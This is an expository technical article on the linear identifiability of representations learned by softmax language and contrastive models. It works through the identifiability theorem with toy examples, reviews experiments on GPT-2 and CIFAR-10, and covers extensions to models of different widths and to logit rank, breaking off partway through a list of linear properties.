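# Linear identifiability of representations learned by next-token prediction and contrastive objectives

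## Representations, softmax predictors and what identifiability means

A neural network trained on a prediction task, such as predicting the next word of a text or the object in a photograph, turns its input into a vector of numbers, called a representation, and computes its prediction from that vector. Two networks trained on the same data usually end up with different weights and representations, even when their predictions agree. Linear identifiability means that when their predictions agree, a single invertible matrix turns one network's representations into the other's.

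Identifiability matters to researchers who interpret language models. For example, if they find a direction in one model's vectors that tracks whether a sentence is true, they will want to know whether it is specific to that training run or shared by every model that predicts equally well. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, extended the result to models such as GPT-2 for a more practical reason. They wanted representations to be reproducible, so that a second training run would yield approximately the same ones.

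### Softmax predictors

The basic theorems concern networks that share a particular last step. The network computes a vector f(x), the embedding, from its input x. It also has a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each label y that it could predict. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

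where the sum runs over all candidate labels y′. Everything complicated about the network, dozens of transformer layers for instance, sits inside f. "Embedding" therefore means the output of that whole stack, and has nothing to do with the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors at the bottom of a language model.

A language model has this form. The input x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or a piece of one), f(x) is the last hidden state, and g(y) is the row of the output matrix that belongs to y. In an image classifier, y is one of a fixed list of classes and g(y) is a column of the final weight matrix. If the last layer also has bias terms, the formula still holds after appending a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias for y to g(y).

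Contrastive models have no fixed list of labels. In the version that Roeder and colleagues trained, x is a patch from the top half of a photograph. The candidates are patches from bottom halves, including the true partner from the same photograph and distractors from others in the batch, and the network has to pick the partner. Here g is also a neural network, because it must produce a vector for any patch, and the sum in the formula covers only the current candidates. The resulting loss is called the contrastive loss, or InfoNCE. Language models can also be described in contrastive terms. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) treats next-token prediction as a matching task in which the true pairs are a prefix and its continuation in the same document.

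Some well-known models do not have this form. For example, Word2Vec, a popular method for learning word vectors, applies an extra nonlinearity to the score. The formula also applies directly only to the last layer, because earlier layers reach the output through further nonlinear steps. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore considers only f(x) and g(y), the representations covered by the identifiability results it builds on.

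Adding the same vector to every unembedding g(y) changes all the logits for a given input by the same amount, and the division in the softmax cancels the change. The predictions therefore depend on the unembeddings only through their differences. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) uses the shifted unembedding g(y) − g(y₀), where y₀ is a fixed reference token, and we do the same throughout for simplicity.

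### A model with three tokens

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and a two-dimensional representation space. Let a be the reference token, with g(a) = (0, 0), and let g(b) = (1, 0) and g(c) = (0, 1). For some input x the network computes f(x) = (2, 1). The logits are then 0, 2 and 1.

Now let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the embedding by A gives f′(x) = (3, 1). We also multiply each unembedding by the inverse transpose of A, which has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

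| Token | g | Logit with f = (2, 1) | g′ | Logit with f′ = (3, 1) | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| b | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.67 |
| c | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |

The two models predict exactly the same thing, for this input and for any other. Their coordinates mean different things, though. In the original model the first coordinate of f is the log-odds of b against a. In the transformed model the first coordinate is that quantity plus the log-odds of c against a. Someone who had labelled the first coordinate "b rather than a" would have a correct label for one model and a wrong one for its twin, and no record of their outputs, however long, could tell the twins apart. (The right angle between g(b) and g(c) has gone too.)

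For any invertible matrix A, replacing f(x) with A f(x) and g(y) with the inverse transpose of A times g(y) leaves the inner product f(x)·g(y) unchanged. This freedom to choose A is called the linear ambiguity. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it, together with the common shift, to choose more convenient coordinates for a language model without changing its output distribution. Two models are linearly equivalent if f′ = A f for some invertible A and their shifted unembeddings differ by the inverse transpose of A.

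This follows from simple algebra. The theorem proves the converse, that if two models make equal predictions, their representations can differ in no other way, as long as the diversity condition holds. This condition requires the embeddings and the shifted unembeddings each to span the whole space.

### Identifiability and what it leaves over

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data, so that unlimited data would determine the parameters. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads when the number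 is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Setting μ and σ both to 1 or both to 2 gives heads about 84% of the time, so no number of tosses and no estimation method can distinguish the two settings.

Ordinary neural networks don't meet this strict standard, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. The theorems are therefore about the functions f and g instead of the weights, and they allow these functions to differ in limited ways. A model is identifiable up to a class of maps if equal predictions imply that two representations differ only by a map in that class. A smaller class gives a stronger result. The table lists the types of identifiability from weak to strong, with an example of how an embedding (f₁, f₂) could change under each.

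| Leftover | A possible second representation | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (f₁, f₂ + f₁²) | Which inputs get the same vector |
| Invertible linear map | (f₁ + f₂, f₂) | Subspaces, parallel differences, whether a flat boundary separates two groups |
| Rotation | ((f₁ − f₂)/√2, (f₁ + f₂)/√2) | Lengths and angles as well |
| Permutation with rescaling | (3f₂, −f₁) | The individual coordinates, up to order, sign and scale |

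The top row guarantees almost nothing, because any two representations that keep all the information in the input are related by an invertible map, however tangled they are. The softmax theorems establish the much stronger guarantee in the linear row, but nothing beyond it.

The classes in the bottom two rows are not quite nested, because rescaling changes lengths, while rotations and reflections preserve them. Once a convention fixes the scale of each coordinate, only signed permutations remain, and these belong to the class of rotations and reflections. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) see little prospect of narrowing the class further. For example, if a coordinate encodes an object's horizontal position, there is no reasonable way to choose whether it increases from left to right or from right to left.

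### Agreement between models, agreement with the world

Researchers use "linearly identifiable" for two different claims, and the literature often merges them. The first, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, is that two models with equal predictions have linearly related representations. The second, which they call structural identifiability, is that a model's representation is a linear map of the latent variables. These are unobserved quantities assumed to have generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object in an image.

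The structural claim is the stronger one, because if two models represent the same latent vector z as L z and L′ z, with L and L′ invertible, then L′ times the inverse of L maps the first representation to the second. The converse is false, as the three-token model shows. Suppose that each text has two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and that the true log-odds of b and c against a are z₁³ and z₂. A perfect model with the unembeddings above has f(x) = (z₁³, z₂). Every other perfect two-dimensional model is a linear map of this one, so all of them are linearly related to each other, but none is a linear map of (z₁, z₂).

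The statistical claim requires only the softmax form, the diversity condition and equal predictions. It assumes nothing about how the data were generated, and it holds even if the predictions are equally wrong. Nelson and colleagues compare this with using ordinary regression to fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Under the usual conditions, the data determine the best slope uniquely, even though no straight line is the truth. The structural claim requires assumptions that latent variables exist, and about how they are distributed and how they produce the observations. The conclusion depends mostly on those assumptions, which can rarely be checked with real text or images, so when a paper in this field uses the word "identifiable", it matters which claim the proof supports.

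The confusion is understandable. Textbooks of mathematical statistics use the statistical sense, while the structural sense comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether more than one structure in a model could have generated a given distribution. Both senses later came into use in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering hidden signals from mixtures of them. They nearly coincide there because, if the data did not arise as a linear mixture of independent signals, there may be no such decomposition, and then the question of whether it is unique does not arise.

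The mathematics of the softmax theorems also comes from ICA. Linear ICA recovers independent signals up to order and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian; with more Gaussian signals, a rotation remains undetermined. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the signals. Darmois had found the reason by 1952. Given two observed variables, one can replace the second by its rank among the values it might have taken given the first, and the result is always independent of the first. Any observed variable could therefore be mistaken for a hidden signal. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to construct whole families of such false solutions, and Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, summarizes their 1999 journal article as showing that the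 solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure". In 2016 Hyvärinen and Morioka used temporal structure to solve this problem. They cut a time series into segments, trained a network to tell which segment a data point came from, and proved that the network recovers the hidden signals if their statistics vary enough between segments. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label, that changes the distribution of the signals in sufficiently varied ways but leaves them independent of one another given its value. Their network learns to tell real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones. Roeder and colleagues then used the same style of proof without the hidden signals. This made the argument shorter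 and extended it to language models, but limited its conclusion to pairs of models.

### The linear representation hypothesis, and how to measure agreement

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models encode high-level concepts as directions or subspaces of their representation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which this holds approximately for some features, from a strong one, in which it holds for all or the vast majority. An invertible matrix maps directions to directions, so identifying representations only up to such a matrix is much less damaging to the hypothesis than identifying them only up to an arbitrary invertible map. The matrix may still not preserve other properties people have wanted those directions to have, such as being at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis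 Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Experiments usually measure how close two representations are to linear equivalence with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given both models' representations of the same inputs, CCA finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each so that the correlation between the two sums is as high as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations. It is 1 when the representations are invertible linear maps of each other and 0 when they are uncorrelated. It needs many more inputs than dimensions, because with too few inputs the weights can produce perfect correlations from noise alone.

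Noisy dimensions can also produce spuriously high correlations in CCA. Most of the variation in a trained network's vectors tends to lie in a few dimensions, which leaves many noisy ones. In their GPT-2 comparison, Roeder and colleagues therefore keep only the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, before applying CCA. This variant is called SVCCA. A smaller problem with it is that two linearly equivalent models may keep different components and score below 1, since an invertible matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others.

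The mean correlation coefficient is stricter. It pairs each coordinate of one representation with one coordinate of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages the absolute correlations across pairs. A score of 1 means that the representations agree up to the order, sign and scale of their coordinates (and a constant offset), which is the bottom row of the table above.

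The two measures give different scores on the three-token model. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance across many inputs. The transformed model has coordinates f₁ + f₂ and f₂. Mean CCA is exactly 1. For the mean correlation coefficient, the best pairing matches f₁ + f₂ with f₁ (correlation about 0.71) and f₂ with itself (correlation 1), so the average is about 0.85. Some papers fit a linear map between the representations before computing the coefficient, and a high score is then evidence only of linear agreement.

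## The linear identifiability theorem for softmax models

Roeder and colleagues proved that equal predictions imply linear equivalence for the whole family of softmax models introduced above, as long as the diversity condition holds. The family also includes BERT, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The proof is a few lines of linear algebra and makes no assumptions about the network's depth or training method.

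Let the first model have embedding f and unembedding g, and the second f′ and g′. Suppose both have d-dimensional representations and the same set of labels, and p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input x and label y.

### The proof

Take any label y and the reference label y₀. Since the models agree on both probabilities, they also agree on the logarithm of their ratio:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = log [p′(y | x) / p′(y₀ | x)].

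Each probability is an exponential divided by a normaliser, the sum over all labels in the softmax formula. Both probabilities on the left have the same normaliser, so it cancels, and the same happens on the right. Only inner products remain:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

One such equation says little about f(x), which has d coordinates. So choose d labels whose shifted unembeddings in the first model are linearly independent, and write these vectors as the columns of a d × d matrix L. The shifted unembeddings of the same labels in the second model form the columns of L′. Stacking the d equations gives

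Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L′ is also invertible, it can move to the other side:

f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ.

The same labels serve for every input, so A is the same for every input. It is invertible because L and L′ are.

Roeder and colleagues assume that both L and L′ are invertible. Marconato and colleagues later showed that only one of the models needs to satisfy the diversity condition. Let the columns of F be the first model's embeddings of d inputs, chosen so that these embeddings are linearly independent, and let the columns of F′ be the second model's embeddings of the same inputs. Then LᵀF = L′ᵀF′. Since L and F are invertible, the product L′ᵀF′ is also invertible, so L′ and F′ must both be invertible.

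The result for the unembeddings follows by substitution. Replacing f′(x) with A f(x) in the equation for a single label gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)·Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

This holds for d linearly independent embeddings, so the two vectors multiplying f(x) must be equal. The second model's shifted unembeddings therefore equal the first model's multiplied by the inverse transpose of A.

The stacked equation also shows why the theorem is true. Its left side is a list of d log-odds, so an embedding is a linear recoding of d numbers computable from the model's output. For example, the smallest GPT-2 model has 768-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The log-odds of 768 suitable tokens against a reference token determine the model's embedding of a text, and that embedding determines the log-odds of all other tokens. If two models have the same log-odds, their embeddings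 are therefore linear recodings of the same list.

### Recovering A in the three-token model

In the three-token model above, the shifted unembeddings of b and c were (1, 0) and (0, 1), so L is the identity matrix. In the transformed model they were (1, −1) and (0, 1). These are the columns of L′, so L′ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by L leaves it unchanged, and transposing it gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This is the A that produced the transformed model.

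Replacing the reference token a with b changes both L and L′, but the formula still gives the same A. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves this in general for models that satisfy the diversity condition. This holds because A must map d linearly independent embeddings to d given vectors, and only one matrix does that.

Roeder and colleagues derive the formula for A correctly in their preprint, but in the next line they omit the transpose and print A as L L′⁻¹. In the example, that matrix would send the embedding (2, 1) to (2, 3) instead of (3, 1). With the second model's unembeddings, b would then have a logit of −1 instead of 2, and c would become the most likely token. The theorem still holds because the transpose of an invertible matrix is invertible, but the error would affect anyone who copied the formula into code.

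### When the diversity condition holds

The shifted unembeddings can span d dimensions only if there are at least d labels besides the reference, so a model needs at least d + 1 labels. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, but many image classifiers have too few classes. For example, ResNet-50 computes a 2,048-dimensional embedding and usually chooses among the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, so its shifted unembeddings span at most 999 dimensions. In the published version of their paper, Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be restrictive for classifiers with few classes. They are mainly interested in models that learn representations for later use, and they call the theorem's application to supervised learning "an interesting curiosity".

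Having d + 1 labels is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the unembeddings of a, b and c are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The logits are then 0, f₁ and 2f₁, so the second coordinate of the embedding, f₂, does not affect them. A second model could replace f₂ with its square, with the length of the text or with a random number drawn once for each input, and still make the same predictions. The proof fails at the step that inverts L, because the columns of L, (1, 0) and (2, 0), are multiples of each other.

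This failure would matter to someone interpreting the model. If f₂ is 1 for English texts and −1 for French ones, a linear classifier trained on the first model's embeddings can tell the languages apart. A second model that stores the square of f₂ has 1 in this coordinate for every text. If f₁ does not depend on the language, no classifier, even a nonlinear one, can recover the language from the second model's embeddings.

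Marconato and colleagues give a similar counterexample with the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding a cosine wave to the first coordinate of the embedding does not change the predictions. These three unembeddings span the plane, but the differences between them all lie along the vertical axis, so the condition has to be about shifted unembeddings. In the same paper, they extend the theorem to models that fail the condition, by comparing only the parts of their representations that affect predictions.

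Roeder and colleagues argue that a neural network with enough labels almost never fails this condition, because its initial weights are random. If the unembeddings are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that d + 1 of them have linearly dependent differences is zero, just as three random points in a plane almost never lie on one line. This argument is correct for the initial weights, but the theorem matters for trained models, and training moves the weights in directions that depend on the data.

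The argument can be partly repaired. With a small enough learning rate, a step of gradient descent is a smooth and invertible map on the weights, and such a map cannot send a set of positive probability to a set of probability zero. The differences are therefore still almost surely independent after any finite number of steps, but they may come very close to being dependent. For instance, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to shrink any component of the unembeddings that does not help prediction. Training can then push the unembeddings towards a line without ever putting them exactly on it.

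Near-failure is almost as bad as failure in practice. Move the third unembedding in the counterexample from (2, 0) to (2, 0.01). The diversity condition now holds, and two models with exactly equal predictions must be linearly equivalent. However, changing f₂ by a whole unit changes the log-odds of c against a by only 0.01. Separately trained models differ by more than that, so f₂ is still more or less free. The published version by Roeder and colleagues mentions such nearly singular matrices, suggests sampling other labels until the matrix is better behaved, and leaves further analysis to future work. Other labels help only if some of them lie well off the line. (Later theorems about models with nearly equal predictions address this problem directly.)

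The random-weights argument also covers only the unembeddings, but the embeddings must span the space too. In GPT-2, they do not at the start of training. The last step before the output matrix is layer normalisation, which subtracts from each vector the mean of its coordinates, rescales the result, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. The scales start at 1 and the offsets at 0, so the coordinates of every embedding initially sum to zero, and the embeddings span at most d − 1 dimensions whatever the random weights are. Adding a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to a single token's unembedding would then leave all the predictions unchanged. Once training has changed the offsets, the embeddings will generally span the whole space.

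### One matrix or two

The original definition of linear equivalence was looser than the one now in use. Roeder and colleagues count two models as equivalent if f′ = A f and g′ = B g for some invertible matrices A and B, which need not be related. Two models can therefore be equivalent under this definition but make different predictions. For example, if A is the identity and B doubles every unembedding, all the logits double, and the probability of b in the three-token example rises from 0.67 to 0.87.

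Marconato et al. and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* instead require B to be the inverse transpose of A. With this requirement, the converse of the theorem holds too. The theorem also becomes easier to test, because a researcher who has fitted A to the embeddings of two models can apply its inverse transpose to one model's unembeddings and check whether they match the other's, without fitting a second matrix.

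The relation between A and B gives a stronger result when a single network computes both f and g. Roeder and colleagues include one such model, from deep metric learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to similar inputs. Here A must equal its own inverse transpose, so it must be a rotation or a reflection. Two such models with equal predictions therefore also have the same lengths of representation vectors and the same angles between them.

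The original statement about g also incorrectly omits a constant vector. Adding (1, 1) to all three unembeddings in the example leaves the predictions unchanged but moves g(a) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). No matrix can map (0, 0) to (1, 1), because every matrix maps the zero vector to zero. Roeder and colleagues lose the constant in their appendix proof when they delete the first row and column of a matrix. The proof in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives the correct relation, g′ = B g + c for some fixed vector c. Shifting the unembeddings removes c, so the statement for shifted unembeddings is unaffected.

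### When the candidates vary with the input

Roeder and colleagues state the diversity condition separately for each input so that it covers contrastive models, whose candidates change from input to input. For any given x, repeated draws of the candidate set must yield d pairs of candidates whose differences are linearly independent in both models. The proof builds L and L′ from these pairs. Since the pairs can depend on x, the proof does not rule out that A also depends on x.

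A can vary, for example, in a speech model that has to pick the true continuation of a clip when all the distractors come from the same speaker as the clip. We can multiply the embeddings of one speaker's clips by an invertible matrix and those of another speaker's clips by a different one, then multiply each speaker's candidate vectors by the inverse transpose of that speaker's matrix. Every inner product the model uses stays the same, because no candidate set mixes the two speakers. Each input can satisfy the diversity condition as stated, yet no single matrix relates the old embeddings to the new ones.

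The theorem therefore needs a slightly stronger condition in this setting. It is enough that the same d pairs, with linearly independent differences, can appear among every input's candidates. Drawing distractors at random from the whole dataset achieves this, since any two items can then appear together for any input. Partial overlap can also be enough. If both speakers' candidate sets could include the same d + 1 clips, with d linearly independent differences among them, the equations for those clips would force the two matrices to be equal.

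### The original experiments

No two separately trained networks make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any of them. Roeder and colleagues ran several experiments to measure how close trained networks come to linear equivalence. They write that the experiments on images "validate" the theorem. The theorem is already proved, but whether training brings models close to the situation it describes is an empirical question.

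The simplest demonstration used a small language model trained twice on the Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of text, with two-dimensional word vectors so that the results could be plotted. The two plots looked different, but the points largely overlapped after a linear map was fitted from one to the other.

A simulation came closest to meeting all the assumptions. Roeder and colleagues drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, divided them into 18 classes by their angle around the origin, and added 20 input dimensions of noise. The embeddings had two dimensions, so 18 classes were more than enough. They fitted one network to these classes and used its predictions as the true labels, so that networks with the same architecture could represent the truth exactly. They then trained two such networks from different random starting weights. Mean CCA between the two embeddings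 reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

The theorem predicts this result, but the experiment's design makes agreement fairly easy. To separate 18 classes arranged by angle in a two-dimensional space, a network more or less has to place them around a ring in the right order. Two networks that do this will have highly correlated representations after a linear map, even if their predictions differ somewhat.

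The second experiment used contrastive predictive coding to match the top and bottom patches of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The networks for f and g each had three layers, with 256 units per layer and a 64-dimensional output. The distractors came from the other images in a batch of 256, so each batch contained many more than the 65 candidates needed. Linear similarity between independently trained models increased during training. It was also higher when the models had more training data, and when Roeder and colleagues increased the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192. They repeated the data and network size comparisons with five pairs of models.

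These trends fit the theorem well, since more data and larger networks should bring both models closer to the true distribution, and so closer to each other. But the experiment measured only how similar the representations were, not how far apart the predictions were. Wider networks may also learn more similar representations for reasons unrelated to their predictions.

The largest experiment compared the four published sizes of GPT-2. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the vectors at every token position in the last hidden layer and in three earlier ones. For each of the six pairs of models, they computed SVCCA with 16, 64, 256 and 768 principal components, then averaged the correlations across pairs. The mean correlation was highest in the last layer. In the published version, Roeder and colleagues report that it approached 1 there, and they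 call this "strong evidence of linear identifiability".

The evidence is weaker than that, because these models do not meet the theorem's conditions. Their embeddings have 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 dimensions, and no invertible matrix maps 768 dimensions to 1,600, so the original theorem cannot be applied to models of different widths, as Marconato and colleagues point out. Keeping the same number of principal components from each model allows a comparison but discards part of the larger embeddings. The theorem also requires the models to make equal predictions, and the larger GPT-2 models predict text better than the smaller ones. The high correlation therefore does not confirm the theorem, since a low one would not have counted against it.

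The difference between layers also has a simpler explanation. All four models were trained on the same kind of text with the same vocabulary, and the last layer is one matrix multiplication away from predicting the same next tokens, so one would expect last-layer vectors to resemble each other more than earlier ones even without an identifiability theorem. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, so it does not imply that they should agree less. A more direct test would train several models of the same width from different random seeds and measure how much their predictions differ and how much their embeddings differ.

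## Language models of different widths and the linear properties they share

The theorem does not cover models of different widths, such as the four sizes of GPT-2. Marconato and colleagues extended it to such models. They then asked which linear properties of a model, such as parallel differences between word vectors, must hold in every model that makes the same predictions.

### Why unequal widths break the earlier theorem

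If two models of different widths make the same predictions, the wider one cannot satisfy the diversity condition. For example, suppose a three-dimensional model satisfies the condition and a two-dimensional model makes the same predictions. We can then choose three texts with linearly independent embeddings in the three-dimensional model, and three tokens with linearly independent shifted unembeddings. The 3 × 3 table of log-odds for these texts and tokens is invertible. But the two-dimensional model computes each entry of this table as an inner product of two-dimensional vectors, so the table has rank at most 2 and cannot be invertible.

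The wider model's representations can therefore contain information that does not affect its predictions, and a theorem about models of different widths has to exclude this information.

### The parts that affect predictions

Let U be the span of the embeddings and V the span of the shifted unembeddings g₀(y). Under the diversity condition, both are the whole space. Otherwise, an embedding may have a component orthogonal to V, and this component doesn't affect any log-odds. An unembedding may likewise have a component orthogonal to U.

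Orthogonal projection, which replaces a vector with the closest point in a subspace, removes these parts. Let M be the subspace we get by projecting all of V onto U, and N the subspace we get by projecting all of U onto V. Marconato and colleagues show that M and N have the same dimension, and that

f(x)·g₀(y) = f̂(x)·ĝ(y),

where f̂(x) is the projection of f(x) onto M and ĝ(y) is the projection of g₀(y) onto N. They call the common dimension of M and N the effective complexity of the model. It equals the dimension of U minus the dimension of the part of U at right angles to V.

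Their example is a three-dimensional model in which every embedding has the form (f₁, f₂, 0) and every shifted unembedding has the form (g₁, 0, g₃). The inner product is f₁g₁, so f₂ and g₃ have no effect. Projecting onto U keeps the first two coordinates, and projecting onto V keeps the first and third. Doing both keeps only the first, so M and N are both the first axis and the effective complexity is 1. (The paper misprints the projection onto V as one that keeps the second and third coordinates. This would make M and N the second axis, contradicting the example's own conclusion.)

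In this example M and N both equal the intersection of U and V, but in other cases they can differ from it. If the embeddings stay the same but every shifted unembedding is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), then U and V share only the zero vector, yet the first coordinate of the embedding still affects predictions. In that case M is the first axis, N is the line spanned by (1, 0, 1), and the effective complexity is again 1.

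### Extended linear equivalence

Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices A and B such that

f̂′(x) = A f̂(x) and ĝ′(y) = B ĝ(y)

for every text x and token y. A must map M invertibly onto M′, B must map N invertibly onto N′, and together they must preserve inner products between vectors in M and vectors in N. The widths can differ, in which case A and B are not square. If the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, nothing needs removing, B is the inverse transpose of A, and the definition reduces to ordinary linear equivalence.

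For instance, the three-dimensional model with embeddings (f₁, f₂, 0) is equivalent to a one-dimensional model with embedding f₁ and shifted unembedding g₁. Here A is the 1 × 3 matrix (1, 0, 0).

The main theorem is that two models with the same vocabulary make equal predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. It follows immediately from the definition that equivalent models make equal predictions, because equivalence preserves the inner products that determine all the log-odds.

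The other direction follows the earlier proof, but with a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix only where that is possible, in place of the ordinary inverse. Choose enough tokens for their shifted unembeddings to span V in one model and V′ in the other, and make these vectors the columns of matrices G and G′. Equal predictions give

Gᵀ f̂(x) = G′ᵀ f̂′(x).

Both sides are the same list of log-odds. Multiplying by Gᵀ loses no information about vectors in M, because the only vector in M orthogonal to all of V is zero. The same holds for G′ᵀ and M′. We can therefore recover f̂(x) or f̂′(x) linearly from the list, which gives A. As x varies, the lists span a space with the same dimension as both M and M′, so the effective complexities are equal. A similar argument with enough texts gives B.

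This makes effective complexity a property of the predictions, regardless of the model's width. It also limits what the theorem can establish about GPT-2. If the 768-dimensional and 1,600-dimensional models both satisfy the diversity condition, their effective complexities are 768 and 1,600, so they cannot make exactly the same predictions. For the theorem to apply, the larger model would have to leave at least 832 dimensions completely unused. Trained models almost never do that, for the reasons given earlier about random initial weights, although they may have many dimensions that barely affect their predictions.

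Marconato and colleagues discuss other gaps between the theorem and practice. If every model could represent the true distribution of text, and training found the optimum, all of them would make the same predictions and be equivalent. But a model of fixed width may not have enough capacity, and perhaps no finite width would be enough. A softmax also gives every token a positive probability, so it can't exactly match real text, in which some sequences never occur. The theorem also doesn't cover models with different vocabularies, though Marconato and colleagues expect a version of it to hold for the tokens the models share.

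### Measuring effective complexity

Effective complexity is the rank of a table built from a model's outputs. Each row is a text, each column is a token, and each entry is the log-odds of that token against the reference token. With enough rows and columns, the rank equals the dimension of M. We can estimate the rank from the model's probabilities without access to its weights.

The rank of a model's logits cannot exceed its width, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. To test whether real text needs a higher rank than models can provide, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fits logits of rank 2,560, the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to next-token frequencies in text. These logits match the frequencies much more closely than the predictions of even the largest trained models in the comparison. On this sample, the errors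 of trained models therefore do not come mainly from their limited width, which makes the assumption of sufficient capacity more plausible. The result may not hold for larger samples, because a frequency table with few rows has low rank whatever text it describes.

### Completions of several tokens

The softmax bottleneck applies only to the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) studied a larger table of logits that also covers later tokens. Each row is a prompt, and each column pairs a possible completion with a token that could follow it. The entry is that token's logit after the prompt and completion, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having logit rank d if no such table has rank above d. In such a model,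 the row for any prompt is a weighted sum of the rows for at most d others.

The architecture does not force this table to have low rank, because adding a completion changes the embedding in a nonlinear way. Golowich and colleagues nevertheless found approximately low rank in a wide range of models. They used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 completions, kept the 50 most likely tokens after each completion, and computed the table's singular values, which measure how much each extra unit of rank can improve an approximation. For OLMo-7b, an open language model, the i-th singular value fell roughly as i to the power −0.536. The values fell more slowly for an untrained OLMo-1b, with an exponent of about −0.374, so the structure must come from training.

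They emphasise that the trained exponent is above 1/2. Above this threshold, the rank needed for a given relative accuracy stops growing as the table grows, while below it the rank grows in proportion to the table's size. However, the exponent is 0.536, only just above 1/2, so the rank can become very large before it stops growing. If the power law held exactly for an unlimited table, capturing half of the sum of squared entries would need a rank of about 8,600, and capturing 90% would need a rank in the tens of trillions. KL divergence gives more direct evidence because it measures the effect on predictions. Between ranks 5 and 500, this error also fell roughly as a power of the rank, at a similar rate for tables of different sizes.

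Golowich and colleagues used the low rank to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense prompts, then predicted each new token by applying the same weights to the logits that followed the nonsense prompts. Over 15 tokens, the total KL divergence from OLMo-1b's real predictions was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for an earlier training checkpoint of the model and 17.56 for the model when given only a short stretch of recent text. To find the weights, they still had to run the model on the target prompt followed by nonsense completions.

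They also proved that models with exactly low logit rank are equivalent to a simple kind of recurrent network. At each step, the network multiplies its state vector by a matrix that depends on the latest token, and it computes its predictions by applying a softmax to a linear function of the state.

### Five linear properties

Marconato and colleagues define five linear properties using only embeddings and unembeddings, with no assumptions about concepts behind the text.

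**Parallel differences.** The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Two differences are parallel within N if and only if there is a nonzero constant β such that, for every text s,

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)].

This condition is demanding because it also applies to texts where one of the pairs makes little sense. After "Take it", for example, "easy" is far more likely than "easiest", so the model must also make one of "lucky" and "luckiest" far more likely than the other, even though neither fits.

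**Relational linearity.** Suppose a text s is followed by a query q, such as "What is the written language?", and then a reply. A model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix R and a vector r such that, for every text s,

f(s followed by q) = R f(s) + r.

This equation has to hold only within a chosen subspace Γ, usually the span of the differences between the unembeddings of possible replies. The matrix R can depend on the query but not on the text. Paccanaro and Hinton introduced the idea in 2001, representing things as vectors and relations between them as matrices. The equation can also hold trivially, for example with R equal to zero when the query is an instruction to reply "42" whatever came before.

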